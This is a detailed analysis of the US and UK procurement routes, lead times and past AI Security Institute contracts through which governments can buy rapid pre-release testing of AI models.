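The paperwork depends on the order's value. For the $300,000 study, the officer only has to record why an exception applies. Above $350,000, the officer must write a formal justification that describes the work and its estimated value, gives the facts supporting the exception, includes the officer's finding that the price is fair and reasonable, and lists any steps the agency will take to remove the barrier to competition next time. The officer's own certification is normally enough up to $900,000. Above that and up to $20 million, the justification must be approved by the agency's advocate for competition, whose job is to question such requests, or by a more senior official.

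The agency must also publish the larger justifications, normally within 14 days of the order, or within 30 days if it relied on urgency. An order signed on day 5 could therefore become public on day 19, perhaps before the developer has announced the model. The officer must first remove proprietary information, and the agency does not have to publish at all if disclosure would harm national security or create other security risks.

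It is less clear whether a known, recurring need for quick tests can count as urgent. For new contracts, Part 6 of the FAR does not let an agency use its own failure to plan as a reason to avoid competition. According to a summary of the overhaul by OPM, the federal personnel agency, the wording changed from "a lack of advance planning" to "a lack of planning", which removes an argument about how far ahead an agency had to plan.

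Part 6 does not govern orders under a multiple-award contract, and the urgency exception for orders does not mention planning. On a literal reading, CAISI could use the exception even for a need it had foreseen. But the officer would still have to show that providing fair opportunity would itself cause unacceptable delay. That claim would be weak for a $300,000 order, where fair opportunity may mean spending an afternoon reviewing four files. It would be stronger for a $2 million order if a developer unexpectedly offered four days of access. CAISI can foresee the need for testing but not always its date, so it should claim urgency only when the date is unexpected. An agency that knew about the access a month earlier and did nothing would struggle to justify using the exception.

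### Schedule and BPA orders

An order under a GSA schedule follows similar steps, but with many more possible suppliers. The traditional schedule rules set no minimum time for replies to a request for quotations of this kind. Suppliers that have never worked with CAISI would probably need longer to respond, though, than evaluators already on its own contract.

Schedule orders have also had their own exceptions for urgency, a single capable source and logical follow-on work. Under the traditional text, an agency could not use the follow-on exception if it had placed the original order without competition. An officer would need to check GSA's current ordering procedures before relying on any of these exceptions.

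A BPA under a schedule avoids most of this wait, and if it has only one holder, the officer can generally order the study directly. The 2011 interim rule set competition requirements for establishing these BPAs and ordering under them, but it explicitly excluded BPAs made under simplified purchasing rules. A purchase under one of those may also need a public notice, because it is not an order under an existing contract.

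### Protests

A losing evaluator generally cannot challenge CAISI's choice on an IDIQ order of $10 million or less. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears most protests against federal purchases, ruled in *Tribal Health, LLC* (2025) that it lacked jurisdiction to consider whether the Department of Health and Human Services, a civilian agency, had improperly issued an order worth less than $10 million. The limit for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard is $35 million.

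GAO may leave out optional extensions when it decides whether an order is large enough to protest. PubKGroup's *Protester Challenged a Sole-Source Task Order* describes a case in which GAO dismissed a protest of an Army order because its base value alone was below the $25 million defence threshold of the time. If GAO values civilian orders in the same way, CAISI could add options for testing later models without pushing the order over the protest threshold.

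A rival can, however, protest an order of any value if it believes the order exceeds the contract's scope, period or maximum value. For example, if CAISI ordered a $300,000 biological study under a contract for cybersecurity tests, another evaluator could protest. A contract holder whose only complaint is that it was unfairly overlooked can go to the agency's ombudsman, but the ordering rules do not suspend the work during the investigation.

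If GAO notifies the agency of a protest within ten days of the award, or within five days of the date offered for a required debriefing, the agency must normally halt work on the order until GAO decides the protest. GAO has up to 100 days to decide, more than three times the longest access period in the June executive order. A senior procurement official can let work continue after finding in writing that this is in the government's best interests, or that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow a delay. The agency can start work before the ten days are up, so an evaluator might finish a very short test before any protest arrives.

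Schedule orders can be protested at any value, so they are riskier than IDIQ orders of the same size. A losing schedule holder could protest the $300,000 study and stop it, although a job that small might not be worth the legal costs. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) reports that on 17 July GSA asked Congress to raise the civilian threshold to $35 million and apply it to schedule orders. GSA also wants a "loser pays" rule for civilian protests, like the one Congress has adopted for defence protests at GAO.

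### Measured lead times

GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) has the best evidence on how long orders take. GAO examined Defense Department awards above $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022 and counted the days from the request for offers to the signed award. The median was 21 days for 183,072 orders, 97 days for 28,302 stand-alone contracts and 179 days for 23,784 new indefinite-delivery contracts. On these figures, an agency that has no indefinite-delivery contract when access opens would do better to buy the study under a stand-alone contract than to set up an indefinite-delivery contract first.

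The 21-day median is too optimistic for AI testing. Nearly a third of the orders came from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys large volumes of routine supplies, often using automation. Almost 90% of its orders had the same date for the request and the signature. Army, Navy and Air Force orders are a better comparison, as the medians for awards between $250,000 and $10 million show.

| Buyer | Order, median days | Stand-alone contract, median days |
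|---|---|---|
| Whole department | 18 | 90 |
| Army | 47 | 64 |
| Navy | 48 | 117 |
| Air Force | 35 | 88 |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 0 | 124 |

The Army's median order was only 17 days faster than its median stand-alone contract in this range. Even at the Air Force, the median order took longer than 30 days. The differences between buyers suggest that order times vary widely. Larger orders took longer, with a department-wide median of 76 days for those between $10 million and $50 million.

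Times also varied by type of work. When GAO combined orders and new contracts, the median was 45 days for professional services and 137 for research and development, and the Army's median for research and development was 247. A laboratory study of a new model could reasonably fall into either category. Fixed-price orders had a median of 15 days, compared with 65 for orders that reimbursed the supplier's costs, but the cost-reimbursement orders were larger on average and probably more complicated.

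Avoiding competition did not obviously save time. In 2022 the median time was 31 days for competed awards and 35 for those without competition. These figures compare different purchases, many of them new contracts, so they do not show that competition speeds up awards. But they suggest that an officer who obtains an exception may still spend weeks on pricing, approvals and other work.

GAO's figures also leave out the time needed to write the statement of work, estimate the cost and find the money, so the full wait for a program office was longer. Its "orders" include purchase orders and calls under BPAs as well as orders under IDIQ contracts. The figures cover the Defense Department before the overhaul, so CAISI could be faster or slower.

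*Procurement Acquisition Lead Time (PALT)*, an Army contracting brigade's planning table archived in 2012, allowed 5 to 45 days for the simplest kind of order, one under a single-supplier IDIQ contract. It allowed 60 to 120 days for a negotiated purchase above the simplified acquisition threshold but below $500,000. These were allowances rather than measurements, but the brigade evidently thought some orders could go through in about a week.

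### The shortest lawful route

The quickest route is an order under a single-supplier IDIQ contract that already covers the study and fixes its whole price, because the officer doesn't have to hold a competition or negotiate. If the contract allows oral orders and the agency has a procedure for committing the money, the officer can legally place the order by phone on the day access opens, with no waiting period, and confirm it in writing.

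An order would realistically take at least one to three working days, assuming CAISI has a template for the statement of work and has already reserved the funds. On Monday the scientists would fill in the model's details and the budget official would certify the money. On Tuesday the officer would check the scope, price and any conflict of interest, and on Wednesday sign the order. This meets the five-day test, but a question from a lawyer or an absent budget official could use up the remaining time. A single-holder BPA under a schedule could be as quick, provided the evaluator accepts the order, but the order would be open to protest.

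An option can be even simpler. CAISI could hold a competition for one study and ask each evaluator to price optional repeats for later models. When a new model arrived, the officer would confirm that the option still met the need and funds were available, then exercise it by changing the existing order. This works only if the repeat closely matches what the evaluators originally priced.

A letter contract lets a supplier start before the parties agree on final terms. An agency with no existing contract to order under can use one only if the head of the contracting office first determines in writing that no other contract is suitable, and the agency must still hold any competition that Part 6 requires. The parties must also plan to settle the terms within 180 days or before the supplier completes 40% of the work, whichever is sooner. In a study with 15 working days, that would be after the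 sixth day.

With four evaluators under a multiple-award contract, the $300,000 order would take perhaps two to four working days, including the comparison of their files. At $360,000, CAISI would need to notify all four and give them time to reply. If it took two working days to prepare, allowed three for replies, and used two for evaluation and signature, the order would take seven working days. If work started on the Monday when access opened, the officer would sign on Tuesday of the following week, which is day 8 and within the 14-day test.

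## British frameworks and purchasing systems

A British buyer setting up a standing vehicle works under the *Procurement Act 2023*, in force since 24 February 2025. Vehicles that buyers began procuring before that date stay under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. According to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance* on transitional arrangements, the older law governs orders under those vehicles until the last resulting contract ends. An AISI official could therefore place two orders on the same day under different rules.

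Both laws provide for frameworks, in which the buyer selects suppliers in advance, and for electronic lists that any qualified supplier can join at any time. Under the 2015 regulations, this list is a dynamic purchasing system (DPS), which the Act replaces with the dynamic market. Buyers can award orders directly under some frameworks, but they must always hold a competition for an order through a DPS or dynamic market.

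### Frameworks

Suppose AISI wants the three-week biological study from the American examples, now priced at £230,000, and has a framework with four evaluators. Under the Act, the framework must state its estimated value, its term, who may order, and either a price or a way of working one out. The term may not exceed four years, or eight for defence and security frameworks, unless the buyer publishes the reasons the purchase needs a longer one. Evaluators cannot join an ordinary framework after the buyer has awarded it.

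AISI would normally have to hold a mini-competition among the four evaluators. It could make a direct award if the framework set out the core terms of the order and "an objective mechanism for supplier selection". For instance, AISI could rank the evaluators when it sets up the framework and send each order to the highest-ranked one available. A rota would probably also count as an objective mechanism, although the American fair opportunity rule probably forbids one. If the framework had only one supplier, AISI would not need a selection mechanism.

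The *Public Contracts Regulations 2015* require the parties to settle more in advance. A buyer with several suppliers can skip the mini-competition only if the framework contains all the terms and objective conditions for choosing the supplier. If the cost of the laboratory were not yet settled, AISI would have to hold a mini-competition among the four suppliers. Under the Act, it could perhaps settle that cost in the order, because the framework has to fix only the core terms. But the Act's framework provisions do not define "core terms", and the law firm Anthony Collins advises buyers to be cautious about the new flexibilities.

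Neither law fixes a minimum bidding time for a mini-competition. The 2015 regulations require a deadline long enough for the complexity of the job. The Act's minimum periods apply to full tendering procedures, not to orders under a framework. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guidance* (2024) on time periods, a buyer setting any deadline must still consider the contract's complexity and the importance of avoiding unnecessary delay. AISI could probably defend a three-day deadline for a study that the evaluators had priced in outline when they joined the framework, but that would be too short if they first had to find a laboratory partner.

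After an ordinary tender, a British buyer must publish a contract award notice and then wait eight working days before signing, which gives losing bidders time to challenge the result. The *Procurement Act 2023* exempts orders under frameworks and dynamic markets from this standstill, but a buyer may still choose a voluntary one of at least eight working days. If AISI had an order ready to sign on the Wednesday after access opened (day 2), a voluntary standstill would delay signing until Monday (day 14). The 2015 regulations also don't require a standstill for orders under frameworks or DPSs, though cautious buyers often observe one.

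If an order under the Act is above the legal value threshold, AISI would still have to publish an award notice before signing it and a contract details notice within 30 days afterwards. The award notice can appear on the day of signing, so it adds little delay, but the model may still be secret then. The Act lets buyers withhold information on national security grounds. Where those grounds do not apply, AISI could describe the type of testing without identifying the model. For orders above £5 million, the buyer must also publish the contract within 90 days and normally set at least three performance indicators. Under an older framework, the buyer publishes an award notice only after the award.

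### Open frameworks

An open framework is a series of frameworks on substantially the same terms, which the buyer awards over a period of up to eight years. New suppliers can join only when the buyer awards the next framework in the series. The buyer must make the second award within three years of the first, and later ones at least every five years. An evaluator founded just after an award could therefore wait years for a place. Existing suppliers can keep their places based on an earlier tender instead of bidding again.

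Orders under an open framework follow the same rules as orders under any other framework, including those on direct award. An open framework suits AI testing better than a closed one if the buyer reopens it often, because an evaluator with a new method can join before it ends. An open framework with a single supplier must end within four years.

### Dynamic purchasing systems and dynamic markets

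A DPS admits every supplier that meets its entry criteria. Under the *Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, the buyer must decide on an application within 10 working days, or 15 if it has good reason, such as needing to examine more documents. For each order, the buyer must invite every supplier in the relevant category to bid and give them at least 10 days to do so. Local councils and other bodies outside central government can agree a shorter period with the bidders, but AISI cannot because it belongs to a central government department.

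The regulations confine DPSs to "commonly used purchases", a phrase that fits routine security tests better than a new kind of study on an unreleased model. The Act dropped this restriction for dynamic markets. According to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance* on dynamic markets, updated in July 2026, buyers can use them for almost any purchase. Buyers cannot cap the number of members or change the entry conditions during the market's life, and the Act sets no maximum term.

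A dynamic market involves more publicity than a DPS because, as Heard explains in Local Government Lawyer, the buyer must publish a new tender notice for each contract. An evaluator outside the market can respond to the notice and apply for membership at the same time, and the buyer must normally consider the application before excluding the evaluator. This helps evaluators unknown to AISI, but it also lets the developer's competitors read the notice.

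The minimum bidding time in a dynamic market is again 10 days, and only bodies outside central government can agree to less. Urgency would not shorten this period for AISI, because the Act's minimum for urgent tenders is also 10 days. A separate round to narrow the field would add at least 25 days, or 10 if the need were urgent. Before signing, AISI would have to send every bidder a summary of how it assessed the bids. AISI could award a contract directly to a member of the market only on separate legal grounds, such as extreme and unavoidable urgency.

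| Vehicle | Can suppliers join later? | Maximum term | Direct award | Minimum bidding time | Mandatory standstill | Notices for an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, 2023 Act | No | Four years, with exceptions | With one supplier, or with core terms and an objective selection mechanism | None fixed | No | Award notice before signature; details notice within 30 days after |
| Open framework, 2023 Act | At each new award | Eight years, or four with one supplier | As for a framework | None fixed | No | As for a framework |
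| Dynamic market, 2023 Act | At any time | None | No | 10 days | No | Tender notice, then as for a framework |
| Framework, 2015 regulations | No | Four years, with exceptions | With one supplier, or with all terms and objective conditions for choosing | None fixed, but long enough for the job | No | Award notice afterwards |
| DPS, 2015 regulations | At any time | Must end by 23 February 2029 | No | 10 days | No | Award notice afterwards |

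The 2029 cut-off applies only to DPSs and similar lists. Capital Law's *Transition to the new Procurement Act* points out that older frameworks have no automatic expiry date, so some may continue past the cut-off.

### The Artificial Intelligence DPS

The Crown Commercial Service ran the British government's shared purchasing agreements until 1 April 2026, when it became the Government Commercial Agency. Public Sector Executive reports that the new agency also took in several commercial teams from the Cabinet Office. Existing contracts remain valid, and older documents still carry the former name.

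The agency's main vehicle for AI services is the Artificial Intelligence DPS (RM6200), which opened to buyers in September 2020 and was due to end in February 2026. *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2025), the official notice on Find Tender, extended it to 23 February 2029 to allow time to design a replacement. The notice also raised the estimated value to £400 million, but suppliers have no guarantee of business. The transitional rules do not allow a later end date.

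RM6200 does not permit direct award. Under Contracts Finder's *Dynamic Purchasing System (DPS) Needs*, the bid pack for suppliers, buyers invite every supplier in the relevant category and allow at least 10 days for bids. Award notices can suggest otherwise. An AISI order of July 2025 is headed "Award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition", yet Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids. The heading was used because AISI invited suppliers already on the DPS and published no new notice.

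According to the Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, the buyer draws up the invitation list by selecting filters that describe the service and exporting the names of all matching suppliers. The list is valid for only two working days, because new suppliers may join at any time and leaving out an eligible one could breach the regulations. AISI could write most of its tender documents months ahead, but it would have to wait until it was ready to invite bids before drawing up the list. Precise filters would help keep the list short.

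Buyers can run the competition on the Government Commercial Agency's free online system. The agency's guide, *Sourcing System* (2020, revised July 2026), explains that the system keeps bids sealed until the deadline, so AISI could not start reading early even if every supplier replied on the third day. Suppliers may also decline to bid, so a long list does not guarantee that the best evaluator will be available.

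An evaluator that is not on RM6200 when access opens could easily miss the order. In a 2026 notice about a contract for an AI platform, the Home Office warns that registration "can take up to 15 days", according to the copy in Stotles' *Artificial Intelligence as a Service Delivery Partner*. The 2015 regulations allow 15 working days, or three weeks. The Home Office scheduled a request for information for 8 September and set a registration deadline of 5 November, the day before it planned to draw up its shortlist. Suppliers therefore had about two months to prepare. AISI could not give that much notice within a short access window, so it would need its likely evaluators to be registered beforehand.

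The entry requirements are manageable for most companies but could put off a small research group. A supplier needs a basic government-backed cybersecurity certificate, £5 million of employer's liability insurance, and £1 million each of public liability and professional indemnity cover. It must also pass a financial check and accept the standard terms without negotiation. The agency charges suppliers 1% of what they invoice, or £2,300 on the £230,000 study.

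### G-Cloud 15 and Cyber Security Services 3

G-Cloud is the government's framework for buying cloud computing. The Government Commercial Agency's *G-Cloud 15* page describes the current version as an open framework under the 2023 Act, running from 6 August 2026 to 5 February 2028. IT Channel Oxygen reports that the previous version, G-Cloud 14, ran until 28 October 2026. The certification company Amtivo says new suppliers can apply when the framework reopens after 18 and 36 months. The tender notice on Find a Tender sets no limit on the number of suppliers.

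G-Cloud 15 permits direct award in every category, whereas G-Cloud 14 permitted it only in some, according to Delta eSourcing, which sells tendering software. AISI could use direct award to buy computing capacity or hosted evaluation software quickly. Buying people's time is harder because the professional services category covers only cloud-specific work. A security check of the cloud system hosting a model might qualify, but a laboratory study with volunteers would not.

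Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission, has its own purchasing system. The Government Commercial Agency's *Cyber Security Services 3* page describes a DPS on which buyers shortlist suppliers and then hold a competition, so direct award is again unavailable. It runs until February 2029, according to Contracts Finder (2022). The agency is designing a replacement under the 2023 Act but has not decided whether it will be an open or a closed framework, according to its *Cyber Security 4* page. Either could provide for direct award, which might let buyers order cyber tests within days without holding a contract of their own.

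AISI has already used Cyber Security Services 3 to arrange testing without a competition for each test. Find Tender's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) records a £150,000 contract to test up to 20 applications a year as needed. Fourteen suppliers bid for it. AISI could do the same through RM6200, which allows contracts of up to four years. It would hold a competition before any model arrived, agree daily rates with the winner, and issue a statement of work for each model. The contract would work much like a single-supplier IDIQ contract, but without a guaranteed minimum unless AISI offered one. AISI would have to set a broad enough scope and a high enough value at the start, because a substantial change could require a new procurement.

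### The dispute over direct award

Direct award saves time by removing the stage at which another supplier could offer a lower price or a better test. Critics also expect it to favour large firms, which officials already know and which can afford to keep a place on many frameworks. The government's G-Cloud 15 tender notice on Find a Tender supports the concern about price. Under the notice, direct awards for professional services use the framework's maximum day rates by default, and it states that competition for these services would probably give better value. The Crown Commercial Service argued similarly for dynamic markets, saying that a competition for each contract ensures that buyers consider every capable supplier.

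There is less evidence that direct award favours large firms in AI testing. Small and medium-sized organisations submitted 13 of the 18 bids for AISI's 2025 order under RM6200, and one of them won. Smaller evaluators can evidently win work through competition, but a single order cannot show that AISI would have chosen a large firm without it.

Defenders of direct award reply that a framework leaves officials little room for favouritism. The supplier has already won its place in a competition and accepted the terms and maximum prices. *Guidance on the award of contracts under Framework Agreements*, by the NHS purchasing body NOE CPC, explains that under the 2015 rules a buyer making a direct award must choose the top-ranked supplier or follow preset selection rules. The buyer must also publish the award, which lets rivals and journalists notice if one firm keeps getting the work.

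These safeguards are incomplete. As with GSA schedule rates, a cap on the day rate does not limit the number of days a supplier proposes. The notices would identify the winner, but the duty to publish the contract itself starts at £5 million, far above the price of one study. A ranking could also go out of date. If AISI ranked four evaluators once and used that order for four years, it would keep sending work to whichever looked best at the start, even if a newcomer had developed better tests.

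Direct award is therefore hard to justify for a large programme that AISI can plan months ahead. But a full competition for a £230,000 study with two weeks of access might leave no time for testing before release. An open framework with frequent reopenings would limit the harm to newcomers without slowing individual orders.

### The shortest lawful route

The table below assumes that a developer opens access on a Monday (day 0) and that AISI has most of its documents ready and needs one working day to assess bids. The table ignores public holidays.

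| Route | Minimum legal wait | Earliest plausible signature |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of work under an existing contract | None | Day 2 |
| Direct award under a framework | None | Day 2 |
| Framework mini-competition with three days for bids | None fixed | Day 4 |
| Competition under RM6200 or a dynamic market | 10 days | Day 11 |
| Open tender, with a planned procurement notice published beforehand | 10 days, then eight working days | Day 23 |
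| Open tender without that notice | 25 days, then eight working days | Day 38 |

A buyer can publish a planned procurement notice to tell suppliers that a tender is coming. If it does so between 40 days and 12 months before the tender, the minimum bidding time falls from 25 days to 10. AISI could meet the 30-day test this way without a standing arrangement, but it would have to advertise the work publicly and assess the bids very quickly.

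Day 11 is optimistic for RM6200, because AISI might have 18 bids to read. It took three days from the closing date to award a framework order in April 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). If AISI worked at the same pace on an RM6200 competition that closed on Thursday, day 10, it would make the award on Tuesday, day 15, and narrowly miss the 14-day test. Any delay in sending the invitations would also delay the award.

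The fastest way to place a new order is a direct award under a framework that already covers the study and fixes its price. AISI could follow the same Monday-to-Wednesday timetable as the quickest American order, but it would also have to check that the top-ranked evaluator was free and publish the award notice before signing. The law requires no waiting period, so AISI could realistically sign on day 2, well within the five-day test. A statement of work under an existing contract could be as quick and would need no new award notice. However, none of the three vehicles offers direct award for a biological study, so AISI would need either its own framework or a testing contract signed through RM6200 before the model arrived.

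## How the UK AI Security Institute has bought testing

AISI buys through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes its awards on the official websites Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. The 11 purchases below total about £31 million, although some values are ceilings and at least one includes VAT. At least four went through RM6200, the government's shared purchasing system for AI services.

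The last column shows the number of days from the closing date for bids to the award, followed by the number from the closing date to the start of the contract. A dash marks a detail missing from the notice. For the four purchases with no closing date, the award date is the day the parties concluded the contract.

| Purchase | Vehicle | Value | Bids | Closing date | Award date | Start date | Days to award / start |
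|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini, delivery partner | G-Cloud 13 | £4.5m | – | 2 Apr 2024 | 5 Apr 2024 | 24 Apr 2024 | 3 / 22 |
| Faculty, threat models of AI safeguards | RM6200 | £298,630 | – | 16 Sep 2024 | 16 Oct 2024 | 11 Nov 2024 | 30 / 56 |
| Smarter Society, fund administrator | DPS | £2.3m | – | 9 Oct 2024 | 21 Oct 2024 | 21 Oct 2024 | 12 / 12 |
| Capgemini, strategic partner | DPS | £1.875m | – | 12 Nov 2024 | 19 Dec 2024 | 19 Dec 2024 | 37 / 37 |
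| Arcanum, security tests | Cyber Security Services 3 | £150,000 | 14 | – | 21 Nov 2024 | – | – |
| Frontier Economics, research partner | None (two-stage tender) | £3m | – | 13 Dec 2024 | 24 Dec 2024 | 13 Jan 2025 | 11 / 31 |
| Amber Labs, strategy services | Shared government vehicle | £4.9m | 4 | – | 3 Feb 2025 | – | – |
| Capgemini, business change | Framework | £4.08m | – | 26 Mar 2025 | 1 Apr 2025 | 1 Apr 2025 | 6 / 6 |
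| Rethink Priorities, cyber and autonomy evaluations | RM6200 | £5m | 18 | – | 1 Jul 2025 | – | – |
| Prolific, study participants | RM6200 | £5m | 2 | – | 21 Aug 2025 | – | – |
| RAND Europe, infrastructure risks | RM6200 | £348,959 | – | 5 Dec 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 14 / 31 |

### What the dates leave out

For the seven purchases with full dates, the median time from the close of bidding was 12 days to award and 31 days to start. These intervals omit the time AISI spent drafting its requirements and the time suppliers had to write their bids, so the wait would have been longer if measured from the day a developer opened access.

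The figures for the four DPS orders with full dates can be roughly corrected, because AISI must give DPS suppliers at least 10 days to bid. If AISI had prepared its documents in advance and invited bids on the day access opened, then at the speeds in the table it would have awarded Smarter Society's order on day 22, RAND Europe's on day 24, Faculty's on day 40 and Capgemini's on day 47. None of these awards meets the 14-day test, and only the first two meet the 30-day test. Only Smarter Society would have started work within 30 days.

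An award date can also be well before the signature. Contracts Finder dates the first Capgemini award three days after bidding closed, but the buyer signed the agreement, DSIT's *G-Cloud 13 Call-Off Contract*, on 24 April and the supplier signed on 25 April, 22 and 23 days after bidding closed. The three-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast AISI can place an order. Faculty's order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), is dated 21 October, five days after the award and three weeks before the contract began.

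The dates for RAND Europe's contract conflict. According to DSIT (2026), bidding closed at 1pm on 5 December 2025 and the contract was awarded on 19 December. But the order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), is also dated 5 December. AISI could hardly have compared the bids and agreed an order that afternoon, so the date probably came from the tender documents. The signature boxes in the published copy are blank, so there is no reliable signature date. The table uses 19 December as the award date.

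Larger purchases did not take longer. The Faculty contract, worth under £300,000, started 56 days after bidding closed. Capgemini's £4.08 million business change contract started six days after bidding closed, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Capgemini had already worked for AISI for almost a year, which may have made the choice easier, and the new contract began on the first day of the government's financial year. The research company Ipsos began a £375,000 evaluation of AISI 97 days after bidding closed, according to DSIT's *AISI Monitoring and Evaluation Scoping study* (2024).

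### Tests, research and support

None of the 11 notices describes an order to test one particular unreleased model. Most of the purchases were for developing evaluations or for support. RAND Europe was hired to work out how government could monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. DSIT's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) describes the Amber Labs purchase only as strategy services for AISI's research unit. The business change contract related to plans to make AISI an arm's-length body of the department.

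Faculty's work came closer to testing. According to DSIT (2024), AISI wanted a partner to study selected closed-source AI systems and map their safeguards and the ways an attacker might get round them. AISI planned to use the results in its own models of how secure such systems are. The work required knowledge of particular products, but the contract ran for more than four months and the notice does not mention access before release.

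AISI has also paid companies to build tests that its own staff can run. Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*, a commercial copy of a government notice, describes a £590,500 contract with Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. The company had to design computer networks resembling those of critical infrastructure, together with the tasks an AI agent would have to complete to attack them from start to finish. For each task, it had to supply a working solution, an automatic grader and an estimate of the human expertise required. The tests had to run on Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. The company could not try the tasks on any model that keeps logs, presumably to keep the tasks out of a developer's training data.

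Gray Swan, an AI security company, had a similar contract worth £440,000. Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* lists two products under that contract: a set of unpublished hacking challenges and a benchmark of how easily attackers can defeat AI agents' safeguards. A third company, Pattern Labs, had a six-month contract that involved weekly meetings with an AISI researcher, according to PublicTechnology. It was to write code resembling serious cyberattacks and assemble requests that a safe model should refuse.

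If AISI already owns a test and a grader, its staff can run them as soon as the developer provides access, without placing an order. For tests that need only a computer, this is faster than ordering through any framework agreement or standing contract. Existing tests are less useful when a model can do something they don't cover, and they become uninformative once every new model passes them. A laboratory study needs volunteers and supervisors each time, even with a carefully prepared protocol.

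The public record may also omit some testing. Several contracts let AISI request individual jobs without announcing each one, and a job to test an unreleased model would probably stay confidential. The notices are therefore much better evidence of how long AISI took to set up contracts than of how long it took to order work under them.

### A partner given successive statements of work

The first Capgemini contract is the best documented of AISI's standing arrangements. Capgemini, a large consultancy, was to give AISI access to AI specialists from inside and outside the company. The contract described the services only in general terms. The two sides were to define each job in a separate statement of work, which became part of the contract once both had signed it.

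Each statement set out the tasks, the detailed charges, any subcontractors, the standard of service and what AISI had to provide. It also capped the supplier's expenses. A rate card fixed Capgemini's staff rates for the whole term, so the main thing left to negotiate was the number of days. AISI did not need a new competition for each job.

The contract's maximum was £3.6 million excluding VAT. The contract lists this as £4.5 million including VAT, although adding the standard 20% gives £4.32 million. The £3.6 million would have covered 15 studies at £230,000 each, but the contract was for cloud support and AI advice, and a laboratory study might well have been outside that scope.

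AISI promised no particular volume of work, and it could end the contract without giving a reason on at most 30 days' notice. These terms are useful if a developer delays a model or withdraws access, but they gave Capgemini less reason to keep specialists free. Every job also needed Capgemini's signature, so the company could in practice insist on a later start if the right people were busy.

AISI could have hired a small evaluator through Capgemini even if that evaluator had no government contract. As with subcontracting under a GSA schedule, the drawbacks are that there is a second organisation to pay and one more for the developer to approve.

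AISI later used the same design with different wording. In November 2024 it sought a strategic partner to help it engage a series of evaluation builders, "with an emphasis on flexibility and pace" (DSIT, 2025). Capgemini won again, but the award came 37 days after bidding closed, and the contract lasted only until 31 March 2025, just over 100 days.

The clearest case for a standing partner is in the contract with Frontier Economics, an economics consultancy. According to DSIT (2025), AISI wanted to commission work "at pace" from a supplier that had built up knowledge of the institute. As research needs emerged, each statement of work would specify the outcome AISI wanted. A supplier that already understands AISI's methods needs less briefing, which could save several days on a short job. The contract is for research and analysis, though, and nothing in the notice suggests that Frontier Economics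 tests models.

Frontier Economics' contract also lasts longer than most. It runs for two years, until 13 January 2027. Of the seven contracts in the table with published end dates, five were due to end on 31 March, the last day of the financial year. Short contracts make budgeting easier but are awkward for on-call work, because developers do not plan releases around the British financial year. If a model had arrived on 1 April 2025, AISI could not have ordered work under the first two Capgemini contracts unless it had extended them. The delivery partner contract did include an option to extend for 12 months.

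The notices give no dates for individual statements of work. A partner contract that already covers the job might let AISI place an order in two days, but no public evidence shows that AISI has done so.

### An administrator for an evaluation fund

In October 2024 AISI hired Smarter Society, a small British company, to administer a fund for evaluations. The institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations it owned, according to a notice from DSIT (2025). It defined evaluations as programs that assess the dangerous capabilities of advanced models. The notice also mentions research on whether models refuse harmful requests and on "jailbreaks", the tricks that get round refusals.

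AISI had to award and manage only one contract, and the administrator could then deal with the separate evaluation builders and pay them from the fund. The contract's full title, given in Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, fits this reading. The £2.3 million value probably includes payments to the builders, since it would be a very high fee for administration alone. Spending it all over the contract's 23 weeks would have meant paying out about £100,000 a week.

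For a small research group, dealing with an administrator may be much easier than joining RM6200, with its insurance requirements and standard terms. AISI could also support many unusual projects without a government competition for each. But public competition determined only who would run the fund. The notice omits the builders' names, who chose them and how much each received. DSIT published it a year after bidding closed and more than six months after the contract had ended, so outsiders could not question the arrangement while it was running.

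The fund bought tests that AISI could use later. It was not designed to provide testers at short notice, but it could be adapted to do so. An administrator could sign terms with ten specialist groups in advance, hold money for their work and pay whichever group was free when a model arrived. AISI would still need rules for choosing among them, and the administrator would have to protect information about unreleased models, which paying for ordinary software development may not require.

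AISI also gives grants, which are slower. The AISI Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project (DSIT, 2025). Applications opened on 3 July 2025 and closed on 1 August, and the notice lists a start date of 1 April 2026, eight months later. That date may be a placeholder, because it is also the listed end date. But grant rounds like this are meant for research projects, and a two-week access window would have closed before the application deadline.

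### A draw-down contract for security tests

A draw-down contract sets the type of work and an upper limit, and the buyer then requests work as needed. The clearest example is AISI's contract for up to 20 security tests a year, bought through Cyber Security Services 3. The supplier, Arcanum Information Security, had to follow CHECK, a British government standard for testing computer security. According to Find a Tender, price was the only award criterion.

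If the £150,000 covered one year and AISI used all 20 tests, each test cost £7,500. The notice does not give the contract's length, so the real figure may be lower. AISI could also use fewer tests, because 20 was a maximum.

This is the closest of the three designs to on-call service, because the buyer knows in advance what it will request and only the date and target are uncertain. But Arcanum's job was to look for security flaws in ordinary software applications, which companies offer as a standard service. A buyer can reasonably compare those companies on price when all of them must follow the same standard. Tests of an AI model's dangerous capabilities have no equivalent standard, so two evaluators could offer very different studies under the same name.

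AISI later hired Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to research and evaluate cyber capabilities and models' ability to act autonomously. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%, according to the notice on Find a Tender. The notice lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million, but includes no reason for the increase. Nothing in the notice shows whether AISI can request separate jobs during the contract, so there is no basis for counting it as on-call.

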